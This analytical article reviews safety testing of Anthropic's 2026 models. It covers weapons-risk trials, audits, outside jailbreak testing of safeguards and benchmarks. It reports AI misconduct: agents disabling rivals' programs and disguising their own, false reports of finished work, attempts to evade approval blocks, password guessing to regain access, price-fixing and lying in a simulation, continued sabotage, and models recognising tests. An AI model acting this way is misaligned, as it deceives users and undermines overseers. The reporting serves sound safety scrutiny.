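*Claude Debuts Another Opus* welcomed Opus 5 as an answer to many complaints about Fable 5, including its refusals of harmless science questions, its price, the 30-day data rule and its absence from most subscription plans. Opus 5 became the strongest model on the $20-a-month Pro plan. The article still considered Fable 5 worth the extra money in some cases, because it recalls facts better and makes them up less often. Companies quoted in Anthropic's announcement were enthusiastic, as is usual at a launch. One that tested Opus 5 on trading tasks reported that it did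 better than Opus 4.8 with about a seventh of the reasoning tokens.

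## What Anthropic tested itself, and what it left out

Anthropic tested the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 far more heavily than the two that followed. Only for that model did it run trials with human participants to assess chemical and biological weapons risks. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic relied on automated tests of those risks and argued that a model no more dangerous than Mythos 5 did not need its own trials. That argument is good for Sonnet 5, but for Opus 5 it depends heavily on one small experiment.

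| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trials on weapons | Expert red-teaming, two uplift trials, a plant-disease exercise | None | None |
| Automated biology tests | Five | Five | Five |
| Simulated audit sessions | About 2,900 | About 2,900 | About 3,200 |
| Training transcripts screened | Several hundred thousand | Tens of thousands | About 1.5 million |
| Use by Anthropic's staff | Extensive | Small-scale | Extensive |
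| Tests on earlier snapshots | Weapons red-teaming, uplift trials, three automated biology tests | Some biology tests | Some biology tests, AI research tests, protein-design experiment |
| Left out or postponed | Live prompt-injection contest | Human trials on weapons, staff survey on AI research, some alignment tests | Human trials on weapons, some alignment tests, live prompt-injection contest |

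Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each went through a live contest in which outside experts tried to hijack the model with hidden instructions. Anthropic was still setting up the Opus 5 contest when it released the model.

Anthropic dropped some tests for the better reason that they had become too easy. By July it had retired CyberGym, because the best models were solving nearly all of it, and an older prompt-injection test called ART. A single ART attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, so the test barely distinguished them. Anthropic replaced ART with a harder test and added two new hacking tests.

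### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. A model reaches CB-2 only if it can help a team through every stage from designing the weapon to using it, so excelling at one stage is not enough.

Anthropic does not claim to know whether its recent models reach CB-1. It treats them as if they do, and protects them with classifiers, defences against theft and a plan for responding to jailbreaks. With these protections, it matters less whether the models actually reach CB-1. A mistake about CB-2 would matter most, because Anthropic has not treated any of the four releases as reaching it.

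### Mythos 5's human trials

Specialists in biological defence, some working for Anthropic and some on a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, tried to use the model at every stage of developing a weapon. They found it helped experts work faster and more broadly. Several experts told Anthropic that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But it also made up citations and data, and tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It often identified a scientific flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway.

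In one uplift trial, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to work out scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high help with most steps, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much worse the teams would have done without the model.

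The chemistry trial did have a comparison group. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. All ten worked alone, and outside experts graded the results. The chemists with the model did significantly better, although in such a small group one unusually good or bad participant could shift the result. Those using the model also had to check its figures themselves, because it presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up.

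The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might reach CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered form of rice blast, a fungal disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on rice blast, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

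The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by that estimate the teams worked between 20 and almost 50 times as fast. No team did the task without the model, so the exercise can't confirm the speedup. It also can't show whether Mythos 5 made up for the generalists' lack of knowledge or whether specialist knowledge mattered less for this task than expected. Still, CB-2 concerns whether a model can stand in for a rare specialist, and three teams without one did at least as well as three teams with one.

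### A judgement close to the line

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It considered the model close to the threshold and possibly already able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also expected the model to help expert teams develop a new biological weapon faster and with a better chance of success.

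Anthropic judged that two weaknesses kept Mythos 5 below the threshold. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It usually accepted the user's framing of a problem, and it overlooked how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic added that models generally do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of them still takes a lot of expertise.

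The last two points are reasonable, but they could be used to discount almost any strong test result, and Anthropic did not say what result would have outweighed them. It also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so they might be worse than they look or might be good enough to work.

Because of these doubts, Anthropic gave Fable 5 broad biology classifiers. Even with these in place, it thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. It rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model. It left the fuller review of that risk to a Risk Report that it had not yet published when Fable 5 went on sale.

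### The rule that let later models skip the trials

Anthropic's rule for models that do not advance the capability frontier is based on the assumption that laborious tests of them would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. For CB-2, that assumption is safe only if the new model is no better than Mythos 5 at the relevant work.

Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming, uplift trials or other tests with human participants when it assessed the chemical and biological weapons risks of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Without the rule, it would have had to recruit and supervise new groups of scientists for both releases, and find experts to grade their work.

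Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to apply conclusions about Mythos 5 to a similarly capable model, provided Anthropic has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed don't change them. This condition is useful because someone with a fixed budget can make about twice as many attempts with a model that costs half as much, and can discard more failures.

Taken together, Anthropic's automated tests suggest that Sonnet 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in biology, but not that Opus 5 was. The table shows the tests for known weapons.

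| Test | Level Anthropic considers notable | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.802 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Viruses for which DNA designs got past at least one screening method | 10 of 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

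Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on three of the four rows. The comparison may slightly favor Opus 5, because Anthropic reported the best score from several snapshots of it, while Mythos 5's scores came from one early version. Anthropic also doubts that differences on the DNA test mean much in practice.

Two more tests, run by Anthropic with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, are relevant to new weapons. In one, a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how well others will perform and designs better ones. Opus 5 did modestly better than Mythos 5 and matched top human specialists. The other is the test of whether altered virus shells will assemble. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version, including those with misleading training data.

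The virus-shell result is awkward for Anthropic. In June it had listed Mythos 5's performance on that test among its three strongest pieces of evidence for CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic did not repeat the other two, the rice exercise and the expert red-teaming, for Opus 5. On the one it did repeat, Opus 5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.

### Was Opus 5 really weaker in biology?

Anthropic based its ranking mainly on the protein-design experiment. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in the other. Nobody helped the models during the 24 hours.

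Three runs can't establish much. If the two models were equally good at this and only one run happened to succeed, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was Mythos 5's. The runs also differed in other ways, since Anthropic used an unfinished snapshot of Opus 5 and ran it once at maximum effort and once at high effort. Mowshowitz suspected that the settings were too high, which is plausible because Opus 5 tends to check its work too much at higher effort. But high is the model's default, so an unusual setting can't explain both failures.

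Some other evidence supports the ranking. In a longer version of the RNA test, each model received eight graded attempts by Mythos Preview to learn from and had 24 hours instead of two. Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on all but one measure. Anthropic also saw several other cases in which Opus 5 spent hours repairing its own checking software and ran out of time. Opus 5 was therefore probably worse at long scientific projects when it worked alone.

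CB-2, however, is about what a well-funded team could do with the model, and as Mowshowitz objected, a skilled user would step in when the model got stuck. Anthropic skipped the uplift trials because it had judged Opus 5 weaker, but the trials could have tested whether Opus 5 was weaker in expert hands.

A small error in the ranking could also have mattered more than with most models. Mythos 5 was already close to the threshold. Anthropic had given Fable 5 stricter biology classifiers for that reason, but released Opus 5 to the public without them. The rice exercise took participants only two days. Recruiting and grading would have added time, perhaps weeks, but repeating the exercise with Opus 5 would have been a much better basis for the decision than three unattended runs.

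### The behavioural audit

Anthropic cut its tests of the models' behaviour much less than it cut its human trials. The largest behaviour test, the automated audit, grew slightly over the summer. It tests how a model behaves when someone asks it for harmful help, or when it has a chance to deceive its user or ignore instructions.

Each session begins with one of about 1,600 short descriptions of a situation (about 1,450 for the two June releases), most of them written by hand. A second AI model, the investigator, turns the description into a scenario. It writes the instructions, plays the user and either makes up the tools' results or gives the tested model a real but isolated computer. If an approach leads nowhere, the investigator can rewind and try another, so one session may include dozens of conversations. A third model, the judge, reads the session and scores it on several dozen kinds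 of behaviour. Anthropic uses every description twice, for a total of about 3,200 sessions for Opus 5.

The scenarios that start from real work at Anthropic include sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine the company and its safety research. Anthropic used 163 of these for Opus 5, up from 86 for each of the June releases.

The judge scores every session on every behaviour, relevant or not, so a conversation about someone's savings also gets a score for political propaganda. This makes the average scores hard to interpret on their own, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. It could not compare Sonnet 5's scores with Mythos 5's, because it had switched to a better investigator and could not repeat the test on Mythos 5, which was off the market at the time.

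Claude models also fill all three roles. Mythos 5, for example, helped investigate itself in June and judged Opus 5 in July. If Claude models share a blind spot, more sessions won't reveal it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic generally took the results of its automated tests too literally, and he quoted a harsher critic, who writes as j⧉nus. j⧉nus thought working towards a score was practically unavoidable, but that confusing the score with alignment itself was one of the most destructive mistakes Anthropic could make.

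The audit of Opus 5 covered groups of AI agents only to a limited extent, as Mythos 5 pointed out in its review of the draft alignment chapter. Mythos 5 also noted that Opus 5 could pass on other agents' claims without checking them. Anthropic plans to add more tests of such groups. It already had reason to, because before Mythos 5 was released, monitoring had caught Mythos 5 agents fighting over a shared workspace. The agents had been put in the same workspace by accident to solve maths problems, and some shut down the others' programs and disguised their own to protect them.

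The rest of the alignment testing shrank. The alignment chapter runs to 119 pages in the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 31 in Sonnet 5's and 41 in Opus 5's. Page counts are a crude measure, but Anthropic says it reported fewer tests for Sonnet 5 because it considered the risks more limited and predictable. Opus 5's chapter no longer has separate sections on whether the model can hide a password or misbehave so rarely that monitors might miss it, though it keeps two other tests of whether a model can evade oversight.

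### Training records and everyday use

Anthropic also reviewed records of about 1.5 million training episodes for Opus 5, far more than for the earlier releases. People read very few of them. Opus 4.8 summarised the records, then summarised the summaries, and researchers looked at the results. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

This method is good at finding common habits. In Mythos 5's records it found reasoning that became almost unreadable during long card puzzles, and in Opus 5's it found the confident guesses that users also complained about. The summarising could more easily leave out a rare but serious problem.

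Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Opus 5 extensively before release, which is probably the most realistic test of ordinary work. For Mythos 5, the company had Claude search a sample of 886 sessions for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. The largest groups were these:

- In 41 sessions, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one of them it reported that a software release was healthy after looking for only one kind of error, and missed tens of thousands of others.
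- In 16, it reported work as finished or checked when it was not.
- In nine, it tried to get around a block. In one case it tried to list a person as the author of its code, so that the change would need one approval instead of two.

Anthropic found similar behaviour when it monitored Opus 5. After someone accidentally logged an early snapshot out of a service, the snapshot tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. For both models, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and it saw no sign that either was pursuing a goal of its own. It had much less evidence about Sonnet 5, because its staff had hardly used the model outside formal tests.

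Anthropic also relied mainly on staff experience to conclude that neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 could replace its researchers, because both models scored too high on the automated research tests for the tests to rule this out. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes" and showed no sign of fixing the problem. His complaint is a little harsh for Mythos 5, since the 886 sessions produced counts of specific failures. It is fairer for Opus 5, where Anthropic relied mostly on a general statement that the model did not seem close to replacing senior staff. Everyday use also provides little evidence about weapons risks, because Anthropic's engineers don't try to build weapons in their daily work.

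### Mistakes in the cards

Anthropic corrected the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 twice in the 16 days after publishing it. The most important corrections changed the description of the hidden limit on AI research and the summary's rating of alignment risk. The others were small. Charts in three sections had the name Mythos instead of Fable, and the card gave the wrong effort setting for Fable 5's best result on a business simulation. The card also described an improvement to the grading of one visual test that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the scores.

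None of these corrections changed a safety decision, and a document of more than 300 pages usually contains some errors. The Sonnet 5 card has an inconsistency similar to the one in the alignment risk rating. Anthropic describes the remaining risk of a catastrophe from known weapons as "low" in its summary but "very low" in the detailed conclusions.

A fault in one of the tests, which asks a model to make a small language model train faster, was more serious. Anthropic discovered that it had been running the test on computers with different processors, so scores depended partly on which machine a model got. When Anthropic repeated the test on identical hardware, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42 times to 61 and Opus 4.7's from 35 to 51. Compared with the corrected figures, Mythos 5's speed-up of 70 times looked like a moderate improvement instead of a huge one. Anthropic disclosed the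 fault itself, but by then it had published faulty scores for several generations of models.

### How long the testing took

None of the three cards gives a start date for testing in its introduction or its chapter on catastrophic risk. Anthropic says only that it tested the models' alignment continuously during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The gaps between launches are a poor guide to how long testing took, because a company can train and test several models at once. Opus 5 came out 24 days after Sonnet 5, but Anthropic had probably been testing versions of it for longer.

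The cards give some clues to when Anthropic did parts of the work. It repeated the faulty speed-up test in June and published the results on 9 June, so it was still producing scores for Mythos 5 in the last nine days before launch. Sonnet 5's week-long prompt-injection contest left out Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they had been withdrawn, so it must have taken place between 12 June and Sonnet 5's release on 30 June. Anthropic probably ran at least part of Sonnet 5's audit in the same 18 days, since it gave Mythos 5's absence as a reason for not comparing the two models.

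The best clue to how long Anthropic had to test Opus 5 is the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, which Anthropic gives as May 2026. The model was released on 24 July, so Anthropic had at most 12 weeks to finish training it and run all tests of the finished version, and less than eight if the data ran to the end of May. But developers can add recent data late in training, so Anthropic may have begun testing earlier versions well before May. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the dates when it completed each final snapshot and ran the main tests.

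## What outside testers had time to check

Anthropic also let outside organisations test its models before release. They tested the June model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 most broadly and Sonnet 5 least. Anthropic rarely published how long they had, but two of the June model's most important testers indicated that it was not long. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, said it would need more time to make a more confident assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, called its testing window for Fable 5's safeguards "compressed".

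This table covers outside tests of what the models could do and how they behaved.

| Release | Tester | Subject | Version | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | METR | Automating AI research | Pre-release snapshot | Not published | Programming interface (API), some information from Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | UK institute | Hacking | Early snapshots | Not published | Not described |
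| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | UK institute | Sabotage of safety research | Pre-release snapshot | Not published | The model's full reasoning, some non-public API functions |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Deloitte panel | Biological weapons | Earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards | Not published | Web search and research tools |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Andon Labs | Running a simulated business | Fable 5 | Not published | Not described |
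| Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan's contestants | Prompt injection | Sonnet 5 without product safeguards | One week | Chat, with the model's identity hidden |
| Opus 5 | UK institute | Hacking | Early snapshots | Not published | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Opus 5 | UK institute | Sabotage of safety research | Pre-release snapshot | Not published | The model's full reasoning |

Artificial Analysis also benchmarked Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 before their launches. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, points out that independent benchmarkers could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic never released it to the public. METR and the UK institute were therefore among the few outsiders who could report on the June model without its extra safeguards.

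### METR's 38 tasks

METR looked at whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. The simplest way to rule this out is to show that the model fails tasks that any model capable of automating AI research could do. Anthropic's own research tests had become too easy for this. METR tried the same approach with 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some based on research work.

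Mythos 5 did too well for the method to put an upper limit on its ability. It generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. The part of METR's report that Anthropic published doesn't include the number of tasks solved. METR still found weaknesses. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

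METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks "fully and reliably". It based this on its own results, which fitted a model roughly on the existing trend, and on a small amount of supporting evidence from Anthropic, so its opinion is less independent than it might seem. METR added that a better and more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

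That remark is weaker evidence of a rushed launch than it first appears. METR didn't have enough difficult tasks to find the model's limits, and an extra week might not have been enough to develop more. Anthropic could have supplied more information without delaying the launch. More time would presumably have helped, but nobody has published how long METR had, so it's impossible to say whether the period was unusually short.

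The remark does show how little anyone knew about the limit of the model's research ability when Anthropic released it. Neither Anthropic nor METR had a test that could find that limit. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, as Anthropic said, but they would also have been consistent with a somewhat more capable model.

Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 have no section on testing by METR, although Anthropic says METR tested the later Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Leaving out Sonnet 5 was reasonable because it was clearly weaker than Mythos 5. It is less clear that leaving out Opus 5 was reasonable, because Anthropic called its research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5.

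### Why Opus 5 did so well on simulated networks

The UK institute tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks with security weaknesses, which it calls cyber ranges. The model starts with access to one part of a network and must find and combine a series of weaknesses on different machines to reach a goal such as stealing data or disrupting equipment.

| Range | What it simulates | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
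|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network with weak security | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 8 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | A similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine | Reached step 21 of 23 | Reached step 22 of 23, but completed fewer steps on average |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Not solved | Not solved, but completed more steps on average |

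The institute concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The difference between six and eight successes could easily be due to chance. No model had solved Doing Life, and only Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower, in three of 10 attempts.

Opus 5 scored well below Mythos 5 at writing exploits on Anthropic's own benchmarks. Both findings can be right, because the ranges require different skills from the benchmarks. Writing an exploit for a browser such as Firefox is difficult, specialised work. The weaknesses in the ranges are more ordinary, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. If the same password works on two machines, an attacker can move from one to the other without writing an exploit.

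This doesn't explain everything, because Opus 5 also trailed Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole multi-stage operations. The benchmark's defensive monitoring responds to the attacker, whereas the UK ranges record detections but nobody acts on them. Opus 5 may be about as good as Mythos 5 against a passive network and worse against one that reacts. Opus 5's lower average on Doing Life fits that explanation, although the defences there are also passive. The institute also tested early snapshots of both models, and the CyScenarioBench result comes from only nine challenges, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

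The range results weaken the general argument that Opus 5 is safer because it is worse at writing exploits. Being worse at exploits hardly matters in an attack on a small company with old software and reused passwords, so protection there depends on the classifiers, as it does with Fable 5. The results do not show that it was a mistake to let Opus 5 search source code for flaws, because breaking into a network is a different activity, which its classifiers still block for ordinary customers.

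It also depends on whom Anthropic exempts from them. Business customers can apply for permission to use the model to test networks by breaking into them. Those who get permission will have a model that the UK institute considers about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks. Anthropic needs to vet applicants with that in mind.

### How hard outsiders attacked the safeguards

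Outside testers tried to get past the cybersecurity safeguards on both Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic gave most of the testers a set of realistic attack tasks that the safeguards should block. Fable 5's safeguards got much more of this testing than Opus 5's.

| Tester | Fable 5's safeguards | Opus 5's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | A few hours, then about two more days; still testing at launch | No results reported |
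| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one approach, about five more trying another | About 100 hours |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker |
| Gray Swan | Public contest with about 100,000 attempts, private contest with 2,000 | Automated attacker, 150 attempts per task |
| ALICE | Time not published | Not listed |
| Unnamed partner | Time not published | Not listed |

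Anthropic estimated that the public contest alone took about 1,000 hours of effort, more than eight times the roughly 116 hours that Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs together spent on Opus 5.

However, much of the work on Fable 5's safeguards was done on Opus 4.8 with similar protections. Contestants in the public competition attacked that model, and Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE mostly did the same. The protections were not identical, because Anthropic has to train the probe that does the first screening separately for each model. Only the UK institute and the unnamed partner are listed as having tested the final launch version. The private contest targeted Fable 5, but Anthropic says that identity checks and the contest's short duration limited the number of attempts. Contestants in both competitions had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not retry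 from an earlier point after a block.

The safeguards mostly held. The public contest produced two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task, and the private contest produced none. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox and complete several easier tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs and ALICE completed none of their tasks.

The unnamed partner and the UK institute tested the same launch version of Fable 5 and got very different results. The partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the harmful single questions. The institute's specialists developed their own jailbreak and got answers to such questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete one. Published jailbreaks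 are a weak test because a developer can prepare for them, so the institute's work is a better indication of what skilled attackers can achieve.

The institute warned against treating its hours as a measure of how strong the safeguards were, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks during testing. Its work is still better evidence of haste than METR's remark. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It launched Fable 5 when a government team had partly broken through and was modifying its attack to try to complete longer tasks. Amazon's researchers found their own way past the safeguards later that week.

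By July, Anthropic had good reason to do less testing, because Opus 5 uses Fable 5's safeguards with one main change, so the earlier attacks also provide some evidence about Opus 5. Trajectory Labs completed one task against Opus 5 with instructions specific to that task, but found no new universal jailbreak. Neither 10a Labs nor Gray Swan's automated attacker completed any task. All three tested an earlier snapshot of the model. Anthropic was confident that the results also applied to the final version because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots, which is plausible. The UK institute had made more progress against Fable 5 in a few days than most of the contractors did, but the Opus 5 results include no comparable attack by the institute.

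The prompt-injection tests also had a gap, because the live contest for Opus 5 was not ready at launch. Anthropic did have results from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that had worked against several other models. An attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. These are good results, but Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give false reassurance, because they don't adapt when an attack fails, as people in a live contest can.

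### Would the models sabotage safety research?

The UK institute also tested whether the models would sabotage AI safety research. In one test, the model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has chances to undermine the research. Neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 undermined it. In a second test, the institute writes the beginning of the session so that the model appears to have already started the sabotage, then checks whether it continues.

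Mythos 5 continued the sabotage far more often than the other models. In June the institute reported a rate of 14% for an early snapshot, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. It repeated the test in July on the released version of Mythos 5 and got 13.6%, so the snapshot was a good guide in this case. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in two of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%.

Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5's result actively dangerous, because the model had not begun the sabotage itself. The institute was uncertain what the result meant for real use but called it noteworthy. For example, a model might start doing something harmful because it misunderstood what a user wanted, then continue after the user's intentions became clear. This concern seems reasonable for agents that work for hours from a record of their own earlier actions.

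Opus 5's score was excellent, but the model may have recognised that it was being tested. When the institute asked models to tell real records of use from synthetic imitations, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time and Mythos 5 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models could also reliably distinguish the sabotage tests from real use when asked, partly because the tests involved unusually high stakes. Models may recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning, so the institute could not be confident that good results would carry over to real use.

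The evidence is mixed on whether Opus 5 is more suspicious of being tested than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 mentioned possible testing less often than Mythos 5. In the UK institute's first sabotage test, Opus 5 mentioned it in 9.8% of cases, while Mythos 5 had never done so in June. The two evaluations used different scenarios, so an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the other.

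Two other outside tests examined how the June model behaved. Meridian Labs and the UK institute ran Petri, an openly available audit with 173 scenarios. Petri averages scores from judge models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic's own audit uses only Claude models as judges. Mythos 5 was about level with other recent Claude models and better than competitors' models on nearly every measure. But Petri's scenarios are less realistic because the model has no real tools to use.

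Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it that only the most profitable agent would be allowed to continue. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. It called this "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and went ahead anyway. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, but refused to commit insurance fraud. It sometimes excused its behaviour by saying that no real person would be harmed. Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better, so test results are not a simple guide to what it would do with real customers.

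### What the US government tested

The US government's role in the testing is the least documented. Officials reportedly helped test Fable 5. When Opus 5 launched, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company continued to work with "our government partners to conduct their own independent testing", including tests of Opus 5.

The statement doesn't name the partners, and the UK institute is also a government body. Axios quoted the statement just after mentioning the Trump administration, which suggests the partners included US officials. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has sections on the UK institute's tests but none on US government tests. There are no published details of which version US officials might have received, how long they had, or whether they finished before the release.

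It is also unclear whether the testing was voluntary. Anthropic's promise of early access, made when the export controls ended, may not have covered Opus 5, which the company said did not advance the frontier. In that case, Anthropic may have offered access by choice, though it had a strong incentive to cooperate because the Commerce Secretary could still bring the controls back.

Axios also reported that before Opus 5 came out, the administration had moved to delay some AI models, but Axios didn't name the models or the companies. There is no public evidence that government testing delayed any of Anthropic's four releases. The June export order came after Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had launched.

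## What the releases meant for competitors

Anthropic's rivals also released many models that summer, most of them much cheaper to use. An Anthropic model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index from Fable 5's launch to the end of August, but its lead over the best rival model shrank from five points to one within a month.

The scores and costs below come from the version of the index in use that summer. Each cost is the average for one task.

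| Released | Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | $1.80 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |
| Mid-June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | $0.32 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 53 | $1.53 |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 55 | $0.55 |
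| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 51 | $0.21 |
| By 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 | $0.26 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 | $0.94 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Anthropic | 61 | $2.03 |

Six developers had a model above 50 points after the launches of 8 to 16 July, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was the closest competitor. It cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, about the same as an Opus model. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) found that Sol needed fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 and came within a point of Fable 5 at 38% of the cost per task. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a higher cost per task for Sol, $1.54, which is still about a quarter less than Opus 5's. Of OpenAI's two smaller models, Terra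 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Luna cost $1 and $6.

Google had no new flagship that summer. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the model had still not been released in September. Google instead released a small, fast Flash model about every five weeks. The fourth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out on 2 September at $0.75 and $3.75 and ranked tenth on the index. But on DeepSWE, a coding test, it matched Opus 5 at about 74% and cost $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus 5. A customer who wanted only that kind of coding could save four-fifths of the bill by using Gemini 3.8 Flash.

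### First place passed from one Anthropic model to another

On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index with harder ones based on agents' work. This lowered Fable 5's score from 64.9 to 60 and put Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. Fable 5 was off the market by then, so Opus 4.8 was the highest-scoring model available, one point ahead of GPT-5.5.

Fable 5 held first place for 45 days, although it was off the market for part of that time. It lost the lead to another Anthropic model, Opus 5, which held it for 39 days. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 then overtook Opus 5 on 1 September, scoring 66 points to 63 on a slightly revised index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

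Anthropic's overall lead was narrow. Artificial Analysis considered Opus 5 and Fable 5 effectively tied when they were one point apart, and by the same standard Fable 5 had been tied with Sol since 9 July. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, Sol took the lead with 80 points to Fable 5's 77, and Opus 5 drew level with Sol about two weeks later.

The choice of tests also mattered, and by September the best model depended on the task. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early that month, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, five points behind Fable 5.1 (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Later in September, Artificial Analysis upgraded the index's command-line test and added one on business workflows, and the two models tied at 53. Epoch AI's index, which combines results differently, had Astra ahead by 166 to 164. Lee's breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,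 but not on software engineering* shows Astra setting a record in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering.

### Cheap open-weight models

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, so several hosting companies can sell access to the same one, and none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. In June, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on the index at four cents per task. Opus 4.8 cost more than 40 times as much per task.

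Anthropic could not match such prices, so it depended on customers having work that cheaper models couldn't do, and the amount of such work was shrinking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in mid-June, and a month later Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, one point more than Opus 4.8. On this index, a Chinese developer had caught up with Anthropic's best public model of late May in seven weeks. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, three days after K3's launch Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that it also promised to release openly and said trailed only Fable 5.

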